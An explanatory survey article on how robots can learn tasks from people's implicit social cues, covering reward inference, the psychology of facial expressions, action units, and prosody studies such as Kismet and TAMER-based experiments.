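# Implicit social cues as feedback when people teach robots

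## What it means to learn from a teacher's reactions

A robot can learn a task from a person who watches it work and judges what it does. Suppose a robot arm is sorting rubbish, and the person watching has one button for "good" and another for "bad". The arm drops an aluminium can into the general waste instead of the recycling bin, and the person frowns. They may then reach for the "bad" button, or they may not because the arm has already moved on to the next object. The frown came first, took no effort, and would have appeared even if the arm had no camera. Researchers who study implicit social cues investigate what a robot could learn from such reactions.

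### States, rewards and signals

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as where the gripper is and which objects remain on the table. An *action* is what the robot does next, and a *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A *reward function* assigns each outcome a number according to how good it is. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used a can-sorting task with a very simple reward function: +2 when the arm put a can into the recycling bin, −1 when it put anything else there, and 0 otherwise. The goal is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Researchers call this total the *return*, and they usually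 discount it, so that a reward *t* steps away counts for γ^*t* of its value, where γ is between 0 and 1.

A programmer usually writes the reward function before learning starts. When a person teaches the robot, the reward function is "in the human teacher's mind" (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020, *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*), and the robot has to learn from whatever the person reveals.

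Some of a teacher's reactions are *explicit feedback*, signals the person gives on purpose to evaluate or direct the robot, such as a button press, a spoken "no, the other bin", or a hand that pushes the robot's arm back. An *implicit social cue* is a facial expression, gaze shift, tone of voice or gesture that carries information about the robot's behaviour without being a formal feedback command. If a system records such cues alongside explicit feedback and uses both, the cues form a *side channel*.

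The two kinds of signal differ technically in how they are translated into feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) represents this translation as a function φ from a measurement *m* to a usable feedback value. The learning algorithm can use a slider's position directly, so φ(*m*) = *m*. A grimace has to pass through a statistical model first, and the model can be wrong. Metz and colleagues treat intention as a separate question, which is useful because people can also frown on purpose. A *spontaneous cue* is one a person produces without aiming to inform the robot; a *deliberate cue* is one a person performs because they know or believe the robot uses it.

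Speech is hard to classify as explicit or implicit feedback. Metz and colleagues classify natural language as implicit because software has to interpret it. Kate Candon, who studies human-robot interaction at Yale, is less sure where it belongs. In Robohub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), she gives the example of someone who sarcastically tells a robot "good job". It is simplest to treat the words as explicit feedback and the tone as an implicit social cue that can contradict them.

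### Learning from buttons, and its limits

The standard way to learn from button presses is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. The trainer watches the agent, meaning any robot or program that chooses actions, and presses a key when something looks good or bad. Each press is recorded as a number *h* for the state and action that just occurred. From these examples the agent learns a function Ĥ(*s*, *a*), which predicts how the trainer would score action *a* in state *s*, and after each press it corrects the prediction using the error *h* − Ĥ(*s*, *a*). It then takes the action with the highest predicted score. Other reinforcement learners add up future reward, but TAMER does not add up future scores. Knox, Glass and colleagues explain in *How humans teach agents* that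 it doesn't need to, because a trainer who judges an action has already considered where it leads, and the only delay is the time the trainer takes to form and express the judgment. The problem then becomes ordinary learning from labelled examples, which is fast. In the study by Li and colleagues, TAMER agents that Li trained on a level of the platform game Infinite Mario reached 120 points in 12 attempts, whereas SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, takes about 500.

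But pressing a button to give feedback takes attention that the person may want for something else. Candon's group had people play a version of Space Invaders with a small humanoid robot, whose help they could praise or criticize. The players gave little feedback because they were trying to play the game. People whose only task is training also give less feedback over time. Li and colleagues cite several TAMER studies in which people gave a lot of feedback early in training and very little afterwards, and they suggest that people tire of giving it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) raises another possibility, that trainers may stop praising an action because the agent has learned it.

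Attempts to get people to give explicit feedback more often have had mixed results. Knox and colleagues built Tetris-playing agents that chose worse moves when their trainer's feedback became less frequent, on the theory that misbehaviour attracts attention. Across all trainers, the frequency of feedback did not differ significantly, and these agents played worse than agents that always made the move they rated highest. The misbehaving agents seemed to draw more feedback only from the more successful trainers, in groups of 10 to 16 people. Candon's group had the robot remind players to give feedback. Players felt better about their feedback when the reminder was about being "a better team" than when the robot spoke of itself as "a better teammate", but they did not give more feedback.

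Reactions that people produce anyway look attractive next to explicit feedback because they are plentiful and demand no extra work. Cui and colleagues expect them to be less informative than explicit feedback over the same stretch of time, and perhaps harder to interpret. One risk they list for their own method is that someone could use it to record people's reactions without consent and infer what those people believe.

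### The hidden reward function

Cui and colleagues give the problem a formal statement under the name *learning from implicit human feedback*. They start from the Markov decision process, the usual model of a task in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, probabilities *T* that an action leads from one state to another, a reward function *R*, a distribution *d*₀ over starting states, and the discount γ. Their version is

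⟨*S*, *A*, *T*, *R*ᴴ, *X*ᴴ, Ξ, *d*₀, γ⟩.

*R*ᴴ is the reward function of a particular human. The robot has to earn a high return under *R*ᴴ without ever observing the function or any of its values. Instead, it receives observations of that person, such as a few seconds of video of their face, from the set of possible observations *X*ᴴ. The observation function Ξ gives the probability of each observation, given *R*ᴴ and the states and actions so far.

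Several features of this definition make the problem difficult. Observations are not synchronized with the robot's steps, so nothing marks which action a frown responds to. The states have to cover everything that affects the reaction, including the person's mood and the rest of the room as well as the cans. Cui and colleagues assume that *R*ᴴ stays fixed, but reactions to the same action can still change because they also depend on what the person currently thinks of the task and the robot's policy. The definition also does not require the person to be teaching. The participants in the EMPATHIC study were observers whose pay rose and fell with the robot's earnings, and the researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

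One way to act under these conditions is to keep a probability for each candidate reward function and revise it with every reaction. By Bayes' rule, after the robot has followed a course of states and actions τ and received observation *x*,

P(*R* | *x*, τ) ∝ Ξ(*x* | τ, *R*) · P(*R*).

Suppose the robot arm at the table starts by assigning equal probability to two possibilities: the person wants cans in the recycling or in the general waste. When the arm drops a can in the general waste, people frown 40 percent of the time if they wanted it recycled and 10 percent of the time if they did not. A single frown then raises the probability of "recycling" from 50 to 80 percent. If a low sun is in the person's eyes, so that the chances of a frown are 40 and 35 percent, the same frown raises the probability only to about 53 percent.

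### Why a reaction is evidence and not the reward

A robot that treated the frown as the reward itself would skip this calculation and lower its rating of the drop by the same amount, with or without the sun. It would also have the wrong aim, since a robot rewarded for smiles could do very well by dropping cans comically. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can express satisfaction or encouragement, but also amusement or frustration. A reaction may also have nothing to do with the robot. In one of Candon's recordings, a player looks confused and upset just after losing her first life, according to the game log.

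An experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues suggests that explicit feedback, such as a button press, has the same problems as facial expressions when treated as reward. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Participants were told beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and for two rounds the dog behaved accordingly. In the third round, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but wasted some steps. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. The average rating for the first step of that round was +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good.

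The state, the action and the goal were identical in all three groups, and the sign of the feedback was not. So the ratings cannot have been readings of a fixed reward function. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that they behave more like what reinforcement learning calls the *advantage*,

*A*^π(*s*, *a*) = *Q*^π(*s*, *a*) − *V*^π(*s*),

where *Q*^π is the return to expect from taking action *a* and then following the current policy π, and *V*^π is the return to expect from simply following π. Feedback of this kind measures improvement over what the learner would have done anyway. It shrinks to zero as the learner adopts the good action, which would explain why trainers fall silent without any appeal to boredom. The participants were using a slider on purpose, so the experiment does not directly show that spontaneous frowns follow the same pattern, though it would be odd if expectations shaped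 people's considered ratings and left their faces alone.

An agent that adds up praise as if it were reward may also get stuck in a loop. If the person praises the arm for lifting a can and barely objects when the arm puts it back, the arm can keep gaining reward by lifting the same can again and again. MacGlashan and colleagues report that earlier research often ran into such "positive reward cycles". People also do not seem to intend their feedback as reward to be added up. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* describes two virtual animal-training experiments that tested whether teachers expect the learner to maximise reward or are commenting on its actions. Both experiments favoured the commentary account. TAMER is already close to this account, since it treats a press as a judgement of an action. Knox and Stone also suspected from the start that trainers raise their standards as the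 agent improves.

To learn from a frown, a robot has to infer the teacher's judgement from their face, then use that judgement to infer the reward function, which represents what the teacher wants. When the teacher gives feedback by pressing buttons, the robot only has to make the second inference.

### Other things people call "implicit feedback"

Researchers mean different things by a teacher's reactions. Cui and colleagues mean evaluative signals that people naturally give in social interaction, such as facial expressions, tone of voice and gestures of the head and hands. *Learning Something from Nothing* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2014) focuses on silence. When a trainer only punishes mistakes, silence means the action was fine, but when a trainer only praises, silence suggests it was wrong, so the learner has to work out the trainer's strategy before it can interpret silence. Metz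 and colleagues likewise suggest that a system can sometimes interpret silence as agreement. TAMER instead skips the update when the trainer doesn't press a button, because the trainer may be inattentive or may have left satisfied.

Other researchers use "implicit feedback" to mean brain signals. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used error-related potentials, which scalp electrodes pick up when someone notices a mistake. Their system estimated the probability *p* that a stretch of recording contained this response, and gave a simulated robot arm a reward of 1 − *p* in addition to signals for success and collisions. Late in training, the arm completed its pick-and-place task 39 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent with a detailed hand-written reward and 0 percent with a sparse one. The brain recordings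 came from an existing dataset of 12 people watching a different robot, so they were not reactions to the arm being trained.

The result shows that a decoded reaction can serve as part of a reward when other signals define the task. This is a form of reward shaping, which adds an extra signal to a task's reward to speed up learning. A classical guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged applies to fixed signals of a particular form, but Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, counts feedback among the things that change during training.

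Candon's current system uses another source of feedback, the person's own actions in a shared task. For example, someone who sets aside an object the robot has just handed over gives it a hint, even if their expression doesn't change. The subject here is limited to cues that people show or voice while reacting to a robot and that an ordinary camera or microphone can capture.

### From a frown to a better policy

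A designer has to work through several steps before the robot can use the frown at the table to sort better, and mistakes in the early steps carry over into the later ones.

1. Judge the cue: find out whether a frown, a nod or a sharp tone carries usable information about what the robot did.
2. Record it, which includes deciding what to tell the person about the camera.
3. Label it, by matching each stretch of the recording to a robot action and to some measure of how good that action was.
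4. Decode it, by training a model (a *decoder*) that takes in recorded cues and puts out an estimate of reward or of another measure of how well the robot is doing.
5. Learn from it: use the estimates to change the robot's policy, and work out which reactions concerned the robot in the first place.
6. Test the decoder on people and tasks that played no part in its training.
7. Combine the cues with buttons, speech and physical corrections, where the person is willing to give them.

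## Does a face show what a person thinks of the robot's action?

When the arm drops a can into the general waste, the person watching may frown, apparently because of where the can went. A robot that turns this frown into a lower reward relies on a chain of events. The person evaluates the action, the evaluation causes a feeling, and the feeling moves the face. A person or program then recognises the movement as an expression, and the robot converts the expression into reward. Each link can fail separately, and different kinds of research test different links.

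| Link | At the sorting table | Research that tests it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action → evaluation | The person judges the drop to be a mistake | Experiments on how trainers rate a learner's actions |
| Evaluation → feeling | The mistake annoys them | Studies of how people appraise events |
| Feeling → facial movement | Their brows lower | Studies that provoke an emotion and film the face |
| Facial movement → recognised expression | An observer or a program calls it a frown, or anger | Studies that show people faces and ask what they mean |
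| Recognised expression → reward | The robot lowers its rating of the drop | Robot-learning experiments |

The virtual-dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues tested the link from action to evaluation, and found that people rate the same step differently depending on what they expect of the learner. Most of the psychology concerns the link from feeling to facial movement, but appraisal theories do without it. In these theories, which *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes, a person's evaluation of an event directly produces parts of the expression. That would suit a robot well, since it needs only the evaluation and not the feeling.

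### Three accounts of facial expression

Basic emotion theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman made famous, holds that people everywhere share a facial signal for each of a few emotions, usually listed as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Ekman asked members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognised these faces with high accuracy, and the New Guineans reliably recognised faces that Americans posed, according to a 2026 review, *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*. The theory allows for variation. An angry person may show only part of the typical face, and *display rules*, which are learned habits about what to show in company, may lead them to hide a scowl or cover it with a smile.

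Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, asked whether the evidence justifies reading an emotion from a face. They argue that a facial expression would have to meet these conditions:

- *Reliability*: people who feel the emotion usually make the face, so P(face | emotion) is high.
- *Specificity*: people who do not feel the emotion rarely make the face.
- *Generality* (they write "generalizability"): the pattern holds across people, situations and cultures.

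They add validity, meaning that the person is actually in that emotional state. Studies almost never establish this, because nobody has an objective measure of emotion. For reliability and specificity, they adopt benchmarks from earlier researchers, under which rates of 70 to 90 percent are strong evidence, 40 to 69 percent moderate and 20 to 39 percent weak. They conclude that the link between emotions and faces is too weak, and too dependent on context, for anyone to infer a person's emotion from their face. They still think that faces carry information. They also acknowledge that their opponents don't believe in a perfect match, and quote two of them, Keltner and Cordaro, as writing that "there is no one-to-one correspondence".

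Crivelli and Fridlund (2018), in *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence*, reject the idea that faces express inner states at all. They acknowledge that this is a minority view, citing a poll in which 80 percent of several hundred emotion researchers agreed that some expressions are universal. On their *behavioural ecology view*, which draws on research into animal signals, people use facial displays to influence what others do. A smile invites the other party to play or be friendly, a pout asks for help, and a scowl presses the other party to give way. Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea treat the wide-eyed gasping face as a threat, whereas basic emotion theory treats it as an expression of fear.

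Much of the evidence for this view concerns audiences. Bowlers in one observational study smiled when they turned to face their companions, not when they made a strike. Barrett and colleagues report similar results for judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in another produced a Duchenne smile, which combines raised lip corners with raised cheeks and supposedly marks real happiness. Interacting with the audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

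Ekman would call a frown at the dropped can a sign of annoyance. Crivelli and Fridlund would call it an attempt to make the arm, or whoever runs it, do something else, which is close to feedback. If they are right, the frown also depends on whether the person treats the arm as something they can influence.

### How often the predicted face appears

In a typical laboratory test, researchers show people a picture or film clip meant to provoke an emotion, ask them what they feel, and code their facial movements from video. Barrett and colleagues drew on a meta-analysis that pooled 76 such studies of 4,487 people in total. The predicted expression appeared in 22 percent of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11 to 35 percent depending on the emotion. Barrett told the Waisman Center (2019), a research centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, that people scowl about 25 percent of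 the time when angry. A later popular article, Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, puts the figure at 35 percent, including partial scowls.

In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found that emotions and their predicted facial expressions had an average co-occurrence of .13 when they counted only complete expressions, and .23 when they also counted partial ones. The intensity of the emotion people reported had an average correlation of .30 with the intensity of the predicted expression. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted expressions.

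Witkower, Rule and Tracy draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023). They argue that the association is strong by the standards of their field, because it is up to one and a half times as large as the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76 percent of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology. They also object that the main analyses excluded studies that compared the same person at different moments, and that the figures for happiness excluded studies of "amusement". Including these studies would have made the association larger.

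Both readings of the numbers can be right. A correlation of .30 accounts for 9 percent of the variation (.30 squared). A correlation of that size is good evidence that feelings affect faces, but a poor basis for judging what one person feels at a given moment.

The objection about same-person comparisons matters more for robots, because a robot sees one teacher react to many actions. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions in competitive tennis*, a 2024 study of tennis matches, found a within-person correlation between the intensity of feeling and of expression of .58 after won points and .64 after lost ones. Each extra point of positive feeling on the rating scale nearly doubled the odds that outside coders judged a player to have shown a positive expression. Both correlations are much higher than .30, though a tennis player who has just lost a point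 probably reacts more strongly than someone watching a robot arm sort rubbish.

All of these figures concern reliability. Barrett and colleagues could not give an overall figure for specificity, because most studies do not report how often the predicted face appears without the emotion. People also scowl when they are concentrating. Unless researchers know how common such false alarms are, they cannot infer anger from a scowl, however often angry people scowl.

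### Faces in everyday situations

Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, investigated whether situations predict facial expressions, without examining what people felt. They used machine learning because doing this by hand would have meant watching millions of hours of footage, as Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021) explains. They analyzed some 6 million YouTube clips from 144 countries, according to Technology Networks' *The 16 Facial Expressions Most Commonly Shared Around the World*. Each of the 16 kinds of expression was associated with particular contexts, such as weddings or sporting competitions, and these associations were 70 percent preserved across 12 regions of the world.

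This is some of the best evidence for generality, but it does not decide between the theories. Nobody asked the people in the clips what they felt, and people choose which moments to film and upload. Both theories can also explain why people smile at weddings. Basic emotion theory attributes the smiles to happiness, while the behavioural ecology view attributes them to the presence of other people to smile at. It is encouraging for robot teaching that situations predict facial expressions at all, but the situations a robot needs to tell apart, such as a can sorted well and a can sorted badly, differ far less than a wedding and a football match.

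People reacting to something on a screen are a closer match to people watching a robot. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), researchers collected 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos in North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of the emotion people reported, although people in Japan differed in how intensely they expressed that emotion.

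A separate line of research tests how observers interpret faces, and its results conflict. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024) found that 21 of 28 dimensions of expression had largely the same meaning in six countries. But *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. Broad smiles, which many people in Western societies associate with competence, may suggest naivety or incompetence in Eastern ones, according to *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* (2026), a paper on the design of interactive agents. These differences matter when people are hired to label videos of a robot's teachers, because the labels record how the labellers interpret a teacher's face, which may not match what the teacher thought of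 the robot's action.

### Smiling at a broken web form

A study of people dealing with a failing machine shows that the obvious reading of a face can be badly wrong. In *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) told 27 graduate students at MIT that they were evaluating a web form. The form kept rejecting their entries and displayed a large timer, along with a false claim that 94.5 percent of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes. It then presented CAPTCHAs, puzzles that websites use to block bots, and rejected every answer. The students explained to a camera why they had been so slow, watched a video of a laughing baby, and recounted a funny memory. In a separate experiment, 15 employees of a large company acted frustration and delight while describing past experiences.

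About 90 percent of the employees did not smile when they acted frustrated, but about 90 percent of the students smiled during real frustration that they reported as significant. Hoque and colleagues trained several programs to sort the clips into frustrated, delighted and neutral, using face and voice. The programs averaged 82 percent correct on the acted clips and 42 percent on the natural ones, where always guessing "neutral" would have scored 38 percent.

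A decoder trained on the acted clips would have learned to treat a smile as a sign that nothing was wrong. Barrett and colleagues likewise found that posed faces match the predicted expressions better than spontaneous ones do. They suggest that people who pose an emotion may be showing what they believe it looks like. Even poses vary. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), actors worked from detailed scenarios covering 13 emotion categories and portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. A 2025 review, *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, calls for more research on spontaneous expressions and describes the link between displays and emotions as better than chance but weak and variable.

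Ekman had observed that people often smile through unpleasant emotions in front of others, which display rules could explain, but the students who smiled at the broken form were alone in the room. Hoque and colleagues suggest that they may have been coping, or being polite to an imagined listener. Crivelli and Fridlund would expect such smiles, since people make faces at crashing computers and at vending machines that keep their change. Defenders of basic emotion theory have objected that if faces were only social signals, people would not make them when alone. Crivelli and Fridlund reply that people are never psychologically alone, even when no one else is present.

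Some experiments support that reply. In one by Fridlund, people watching a pleasant video smiled as much when they believed friends were watching it in another room as when the friends sat with them. But the reply is too easy to make if a researcher can explain any solitary frown afterwards by saying the person imagined an audience. Crivelli and Fridlund make a similar complaint about display rules, which they say their opponents invoke only when a face doesn't match the prediction.

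Hoque and colleagues also looked at whether the two kinds of smile differ. They showed ten people 34 silent clips of smiles, 20 from students filling in the form and 14 from students watching the baby. The viewers labelled 84 percent of the delighted smiles correctly but only 54 percent of the frustrated ones. A program that tracked the strength of each smile over time labelled 92 percent of the clips correctly. The most useful feature was how the smile's strength changed from beginning to end. Some students' delighted smiles built up gradually to a peak.

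That 92 percent is probably optimistic. The clips came from at most 27 people, so some people appeared in both the training and the test data, and the students were typing in one condition and watching a video in the other. Individuals also differed a great deal. Some smiled much more strongly in delight than in frustration, but one student whose smiles Hoque and colleagues plotted showed similar patterns in both. Smiles are a poor guide in robot studies too. They were only weakly linked to reward in the EMPATHIC data, and people smile at a coffee robot's errors.

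### What one frown is worth

Suppose that a particular person frowns after 30 percent of the arm's bad actions and 10 percent of its good ones. The arm has just acted, and the robot considers it equally likely that the action was good or bad. Then the person frowns. By Bayes' rule,

P(bad | frown) = (0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.50) = 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75.

One frown moves the robot's belief that the action was bad from 50 to 75 percent. Now suppose that the same person smiles after 40 percent of bad actions and 40 percent of good ones:

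P(bad | smile) = (0.40 × 0.50) / (0.40 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.50) = 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50.

If a person smiles equally often after actions they like and actions they dislike, a smile shouldn't change the robot's belief about what they think of its action. This is true even if they smile after 90 percent of both. Hoque and colleagues found roughly this pattern, since almost all their students smiled whether they were frustrated or delighted.

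How much a robot can learn from a face depends on the ratio between the two frequencies, or *likelihood ratio*. This is 3 for the frown and 1 for the smile, so the robot can learn from the frown but not from the smile. On the reliability benchmarks that Barrett and colleagues use, the smile would still rank higher, because a face that appears 90 percent of the time is strong evidence of reliability and one that appears 30 percent of the time is weak evidence.

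Low reliability does slow the robot's learning. If half the arm's actions are bad, this person frowns after only one action in five, and the absence of a frown lowers the probability that an action was bad only from 50 to about 44 percent. The starting probability also matters. Once the arm has improved so that one action in ten is bad, the same frown raises the probability only from 10 to 25 percent, so most frowns would be false alarms.

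So a robot needs a cue that this person, in this setting, shows more often after good actions than after bad ones, or the reverse. This requires less than recognising emotions, because the robot does not have to know whether a frown comes from anger, confusion or effort, and the frown does not have to mean the same thing on another person's face. Such a difference is compatible with all three accounts of facial expression, so a designer does not have to wait for psychologists to agree. But somebody has to measure how often the cue follows each kind of action, using actions already known to be good or bad, and some of that work would be unnecessary if a universal code linked faces to emotions. The measurements may also stop holding when the person gets tired or a colleague walks in.

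Crivelli and Fridlund describe a robotics project in which people taught a robot the names of objects while a camera recorded their faces, head movements and gaze. The researchers labelled each clip by whether the robot had identified the object correctly, without deciding what the teacher felt. Their program used a face model fitted to each participant and told success from failure about as accurately as the average human observer, even though reactions varied considerably between people and from one trial to the next.

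### Action units

Many systems that detect facial expressions describe them using *action units*, which come from the Facial Action Coding System that Ekman and Friesen published in 1978. Each action unit is a visible movement that corresponds to a particular facial muscle or group of muscles. Action unit 1 raises the inner brows, 4 lowers the brows, 6 raises the cheeks and 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. A Duchenne smile combines 6 and 12. The codes record which movements occurred and how strong they were, not what the movements mean, so researchers who reject Ekman's theory of emotion can still use them.

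Emotion labels leave out information that a robot might need. Barrett and colleagues reproduce a recent list of proposed expressions in which lowered brows are part of the faces for anger, confusion, fear, pain and sadness, and raised lip corners are part of those for happiness, amusement, contentment, interest, coyness and embarrassment. A program that outputs only "anger" when it detects lowered brows has selected one of several possible emotions, and the decoder cannot undo a wrong selection. If the program passes on the action units instead, the decoder can learn from examples that this person's brows lower after mistakes, whatever the person is feeling.

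A given facial movement may still carry no usable signal. In *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context* (2017), 29 people watched emotional films, and their reported feelings were significantly related to only three of the 20 action units tested: the inner brow raiser, the lid tightener and the upper lip raiser.

Detecting action units is also harder outside the laboratory. Human coders train for weeks and code video slowly, frame by frame. Software agrees with expert coders more than 90 percent of the time when people pose facing the camera in good light, but Barrett and colleagues report that its accuracy fell below 83 percent in a 2017 competition that used more everyday images. Even that figure overstates how well the software works, because most action units are absent from most images, so a program could score well by rarely detecting anything.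 F1, a stricter measure that runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed movements and false detections, was below .65. When a teacher looks down at the bins, turns away or rests a hand on their mouth, the robot's camera records an image that is harder to analyze than a posed one.

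## Tone of voice, head movements and hand gestures as feedback

A teacher who has turned away from the camera can still groan, say "no" sharply or point at the correct bin. A microphone picks up their voice whichever way they face, and a camera can follow their head or arm even when it is too far away to make out their eyebrows. But these cues can be hard to interpret as feedback, because a teacher may also raise their voice or move a hand to tell the robot what to do next, whereas a frown usually concerns something that has just happened.

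### What software measures in a voice

*Prosody* is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and tone of speech, apart from the words. A microphone records air pressure thousands of times a second. Software cuts the recording into frames of perhaps 10 milliseconds and measures a few basic quantities:

- *Pitch* is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, in cycles per second (hertz). Only voiced sounds such as vowels have a pitch, so the software ignores silence and sounds like "s".
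- *Energy* is the average of the squared pressure readings, *E* = (1/*N*) Σ *x*ᵢ², where *x*₁ to *x*_N are the readings. A shout has far more energy than a murmur.
- *Timing* covers how long an utterance lasts, how many words the speaker fits into a second, and where they pause.

The program then summarises each utterance with figures such as its mean pitch, its highest energy or the slope of its pitch.

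The speed, loudness and pitch of speech show how agitated a speaker is more readily than whether they are pleased. Fear, anger and joy all make speech faster, louder and higher, as Breazeal and Aryananda explain in *Recognition of Affective Communicative Intent in Robot-Directed Speech* (2002). A person could say the same loud, high "oh!" when a robot drops an object in exactly the right place or when it smashes a jar. To tell praise from blame, a decoder also needs the shape of the pitch over time, the words, or recordings of how this particular person praises and scolds.

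### Praise and prohibition in speech to Kismet

Breazeal and Aryananda relied on how the speaker's pitch rises and falls. They worked with Kismet, a robot head at MIT with movable ears, eyebrows and lips, and drew on the psychologist Anne Fernald's research into how mothers speak to infants. In such speech, praise has an exaggerated rise and fall in pitch, while prohibition is low, loud and clipped. Calls for attention tend to rise in pitch, and comforting speech tends to fall.

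Their program ignored the words and sorted each utterance into praise, prohibition, a call for attention, comfort or neutral speech. It first used energy to separate comforting and quiet neutral speech from everything else. Among the louder utterances, it picked out prohibitions by their low mean pitch and by how much their pitch and energy varied. It then looked for a rise and fall in pitch to separate praise from calls for attention. This last step was the hardest, and the program was right only 70.5 percent of the time.

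The training data were 726 utterances by two women who often acted as Kismet's caregivers. The program correctly classified 82 percent of 371 new utterances by the same women, including 78 of 80 prohibitions. It never mistook praise for prohibition or the reverse, the errors that would do the most harm in teaching.

Five other women, speaking five languages, then praised, scolded, called and comforted Kismet at the researchers' request. An observer rated how strongly each utterance conveyed its message. The program recognised 20 of the 23 strong prohibitions, but only 12 of the 36 medium ones and 6 of the 20 weak ones. It usually missed mild disapproval altogether, but it never classified a prohibition as praise. It also misread many calls for attention, because the women often said "Kismet" with the rise and fall typical of praise. If a robot learned from this signal, someone who called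 its name to stop it making a mistake could end up rewarding the mistake.

Both groups gave their cues deliberately, and Kismet's infant-like appearance encouraged them to exaggerate. The program's output changed Kismet's simulated emotions and its expression but did not teach the robot a task.

### Learning a task from tone

Kim and Scassellati (2007), in *Learning to refine behavior using prosodic feedback*, used tone of voice to teach a robot. Their humanoid, Nico, waved by swinging its elbow, and it had to find the size and speed of wave that its tutor wanted. After each wave the tutor spoke, and a program measured 15 prosodic features of the utterance. The program then found the three most similar labelled recordings of the same tutor and took their majority label, approval or disapproval. Nico used this label as the reward in Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate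 of the return each action will bring. Nico learned the desired wave, but the test was easy, with one speaker, nine possible waves and a classifier fitted to that speaker's voice.

Tone could also add detail to explicit feedback. In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, Knierim, Jain and colleagues (2024) recruited 14 people to teach an on-screen robot to carry a nut to a squirrel while avoiding bombs. The teachers could say only "yes" and "no", and the researchers told them to speak as they would to a two-year-old. A second participant, who did not know the task, secretly steered the robot by listening to the teachers.

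Thirteen of the 14 teachers said "no" significantly more loudly than "yes". A robot that recognises the words does not need loudness to tell them apart, but tone could help it judge how good or bad an action was. The evidence for this was weak. Knierim and colleagues multiplied loudness by +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", then compared the result with each action's advantage, meaning how it compared with the best action available. The two were significantly correlated for only three teachers. The correlation was weakly positive for two of them and negative for the third, who was more emphatic when the word did not fit the action. Across all the teachers there was no significant relationship.

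Even so, adding prosody to TAMER, the method that learns to predict a trainer's feedback, gave significantly better policies for three of the four teachers whose recordings the researchers used. They tested this on stored data, so no teacher responded to what the robot had learned. Anyone who copies the approach has to keep the loudness multiplier positive. Subtracting each person's average loudness, a common way to adjust for naturally loud and quiet speakers, gives quiet speech a negative value, which would turn a soft "no" into praise.

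In a second study, one person played three Atari games while saying "yes" and "no" to a program that was learning from the demonstration. A higher-pitched "yes" tended to accompany larger rewards, while a higher-pitched "no" tended to accompany smaller ones. Training with both the words and their pitch raised the average score in all three games, from 1,235 to 1,781 in Space Invaders but only from 679 to 704 in Seaquest. The comparison system used no speech at all, so the words may account for much of the gain.

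Laughter is also a vocal cue. In *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot* (Weber, Ritschel and colleagues, 2018), a robot chose its jokes based on its audience's laughs and smiles. The 24 participants were listeners rather than teachers. Comedy is unusual because the goal is to make people laugh, so a laugh comes close to being the reward itself.

### Voices during demonstrations

In *Understanding Acoustic Patterns of Human Teachers Demonstrating Manipulation Tasks to Robots*, Saran, Desai and colleagues (2022) recorded students showing a Sawyer robot arm how to open a box and how to cut a wooden banana. Each person demonstrated the tasks both by doing them on camera and by moving the robot's arm by hand. The researchers analysed recordings from 18 people. They had asked half to narrate and told the others only that the robot could watch and listen.

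People asked to narrate talked for 72 percent of the time they spent moving the arm, and the others talked for 28 percent. Annotators heard frustration during 15 percent of the time that narrators spent making errors and about 1 percent of the rest of their time, but with so few people this difference was not statistically significant. The annotators heard no frustration in the speech of those who had not been asked to narrate, even during errors. This result is a concern for designers who hope to collect spontaneous sighs and groans without asking people to narrate.

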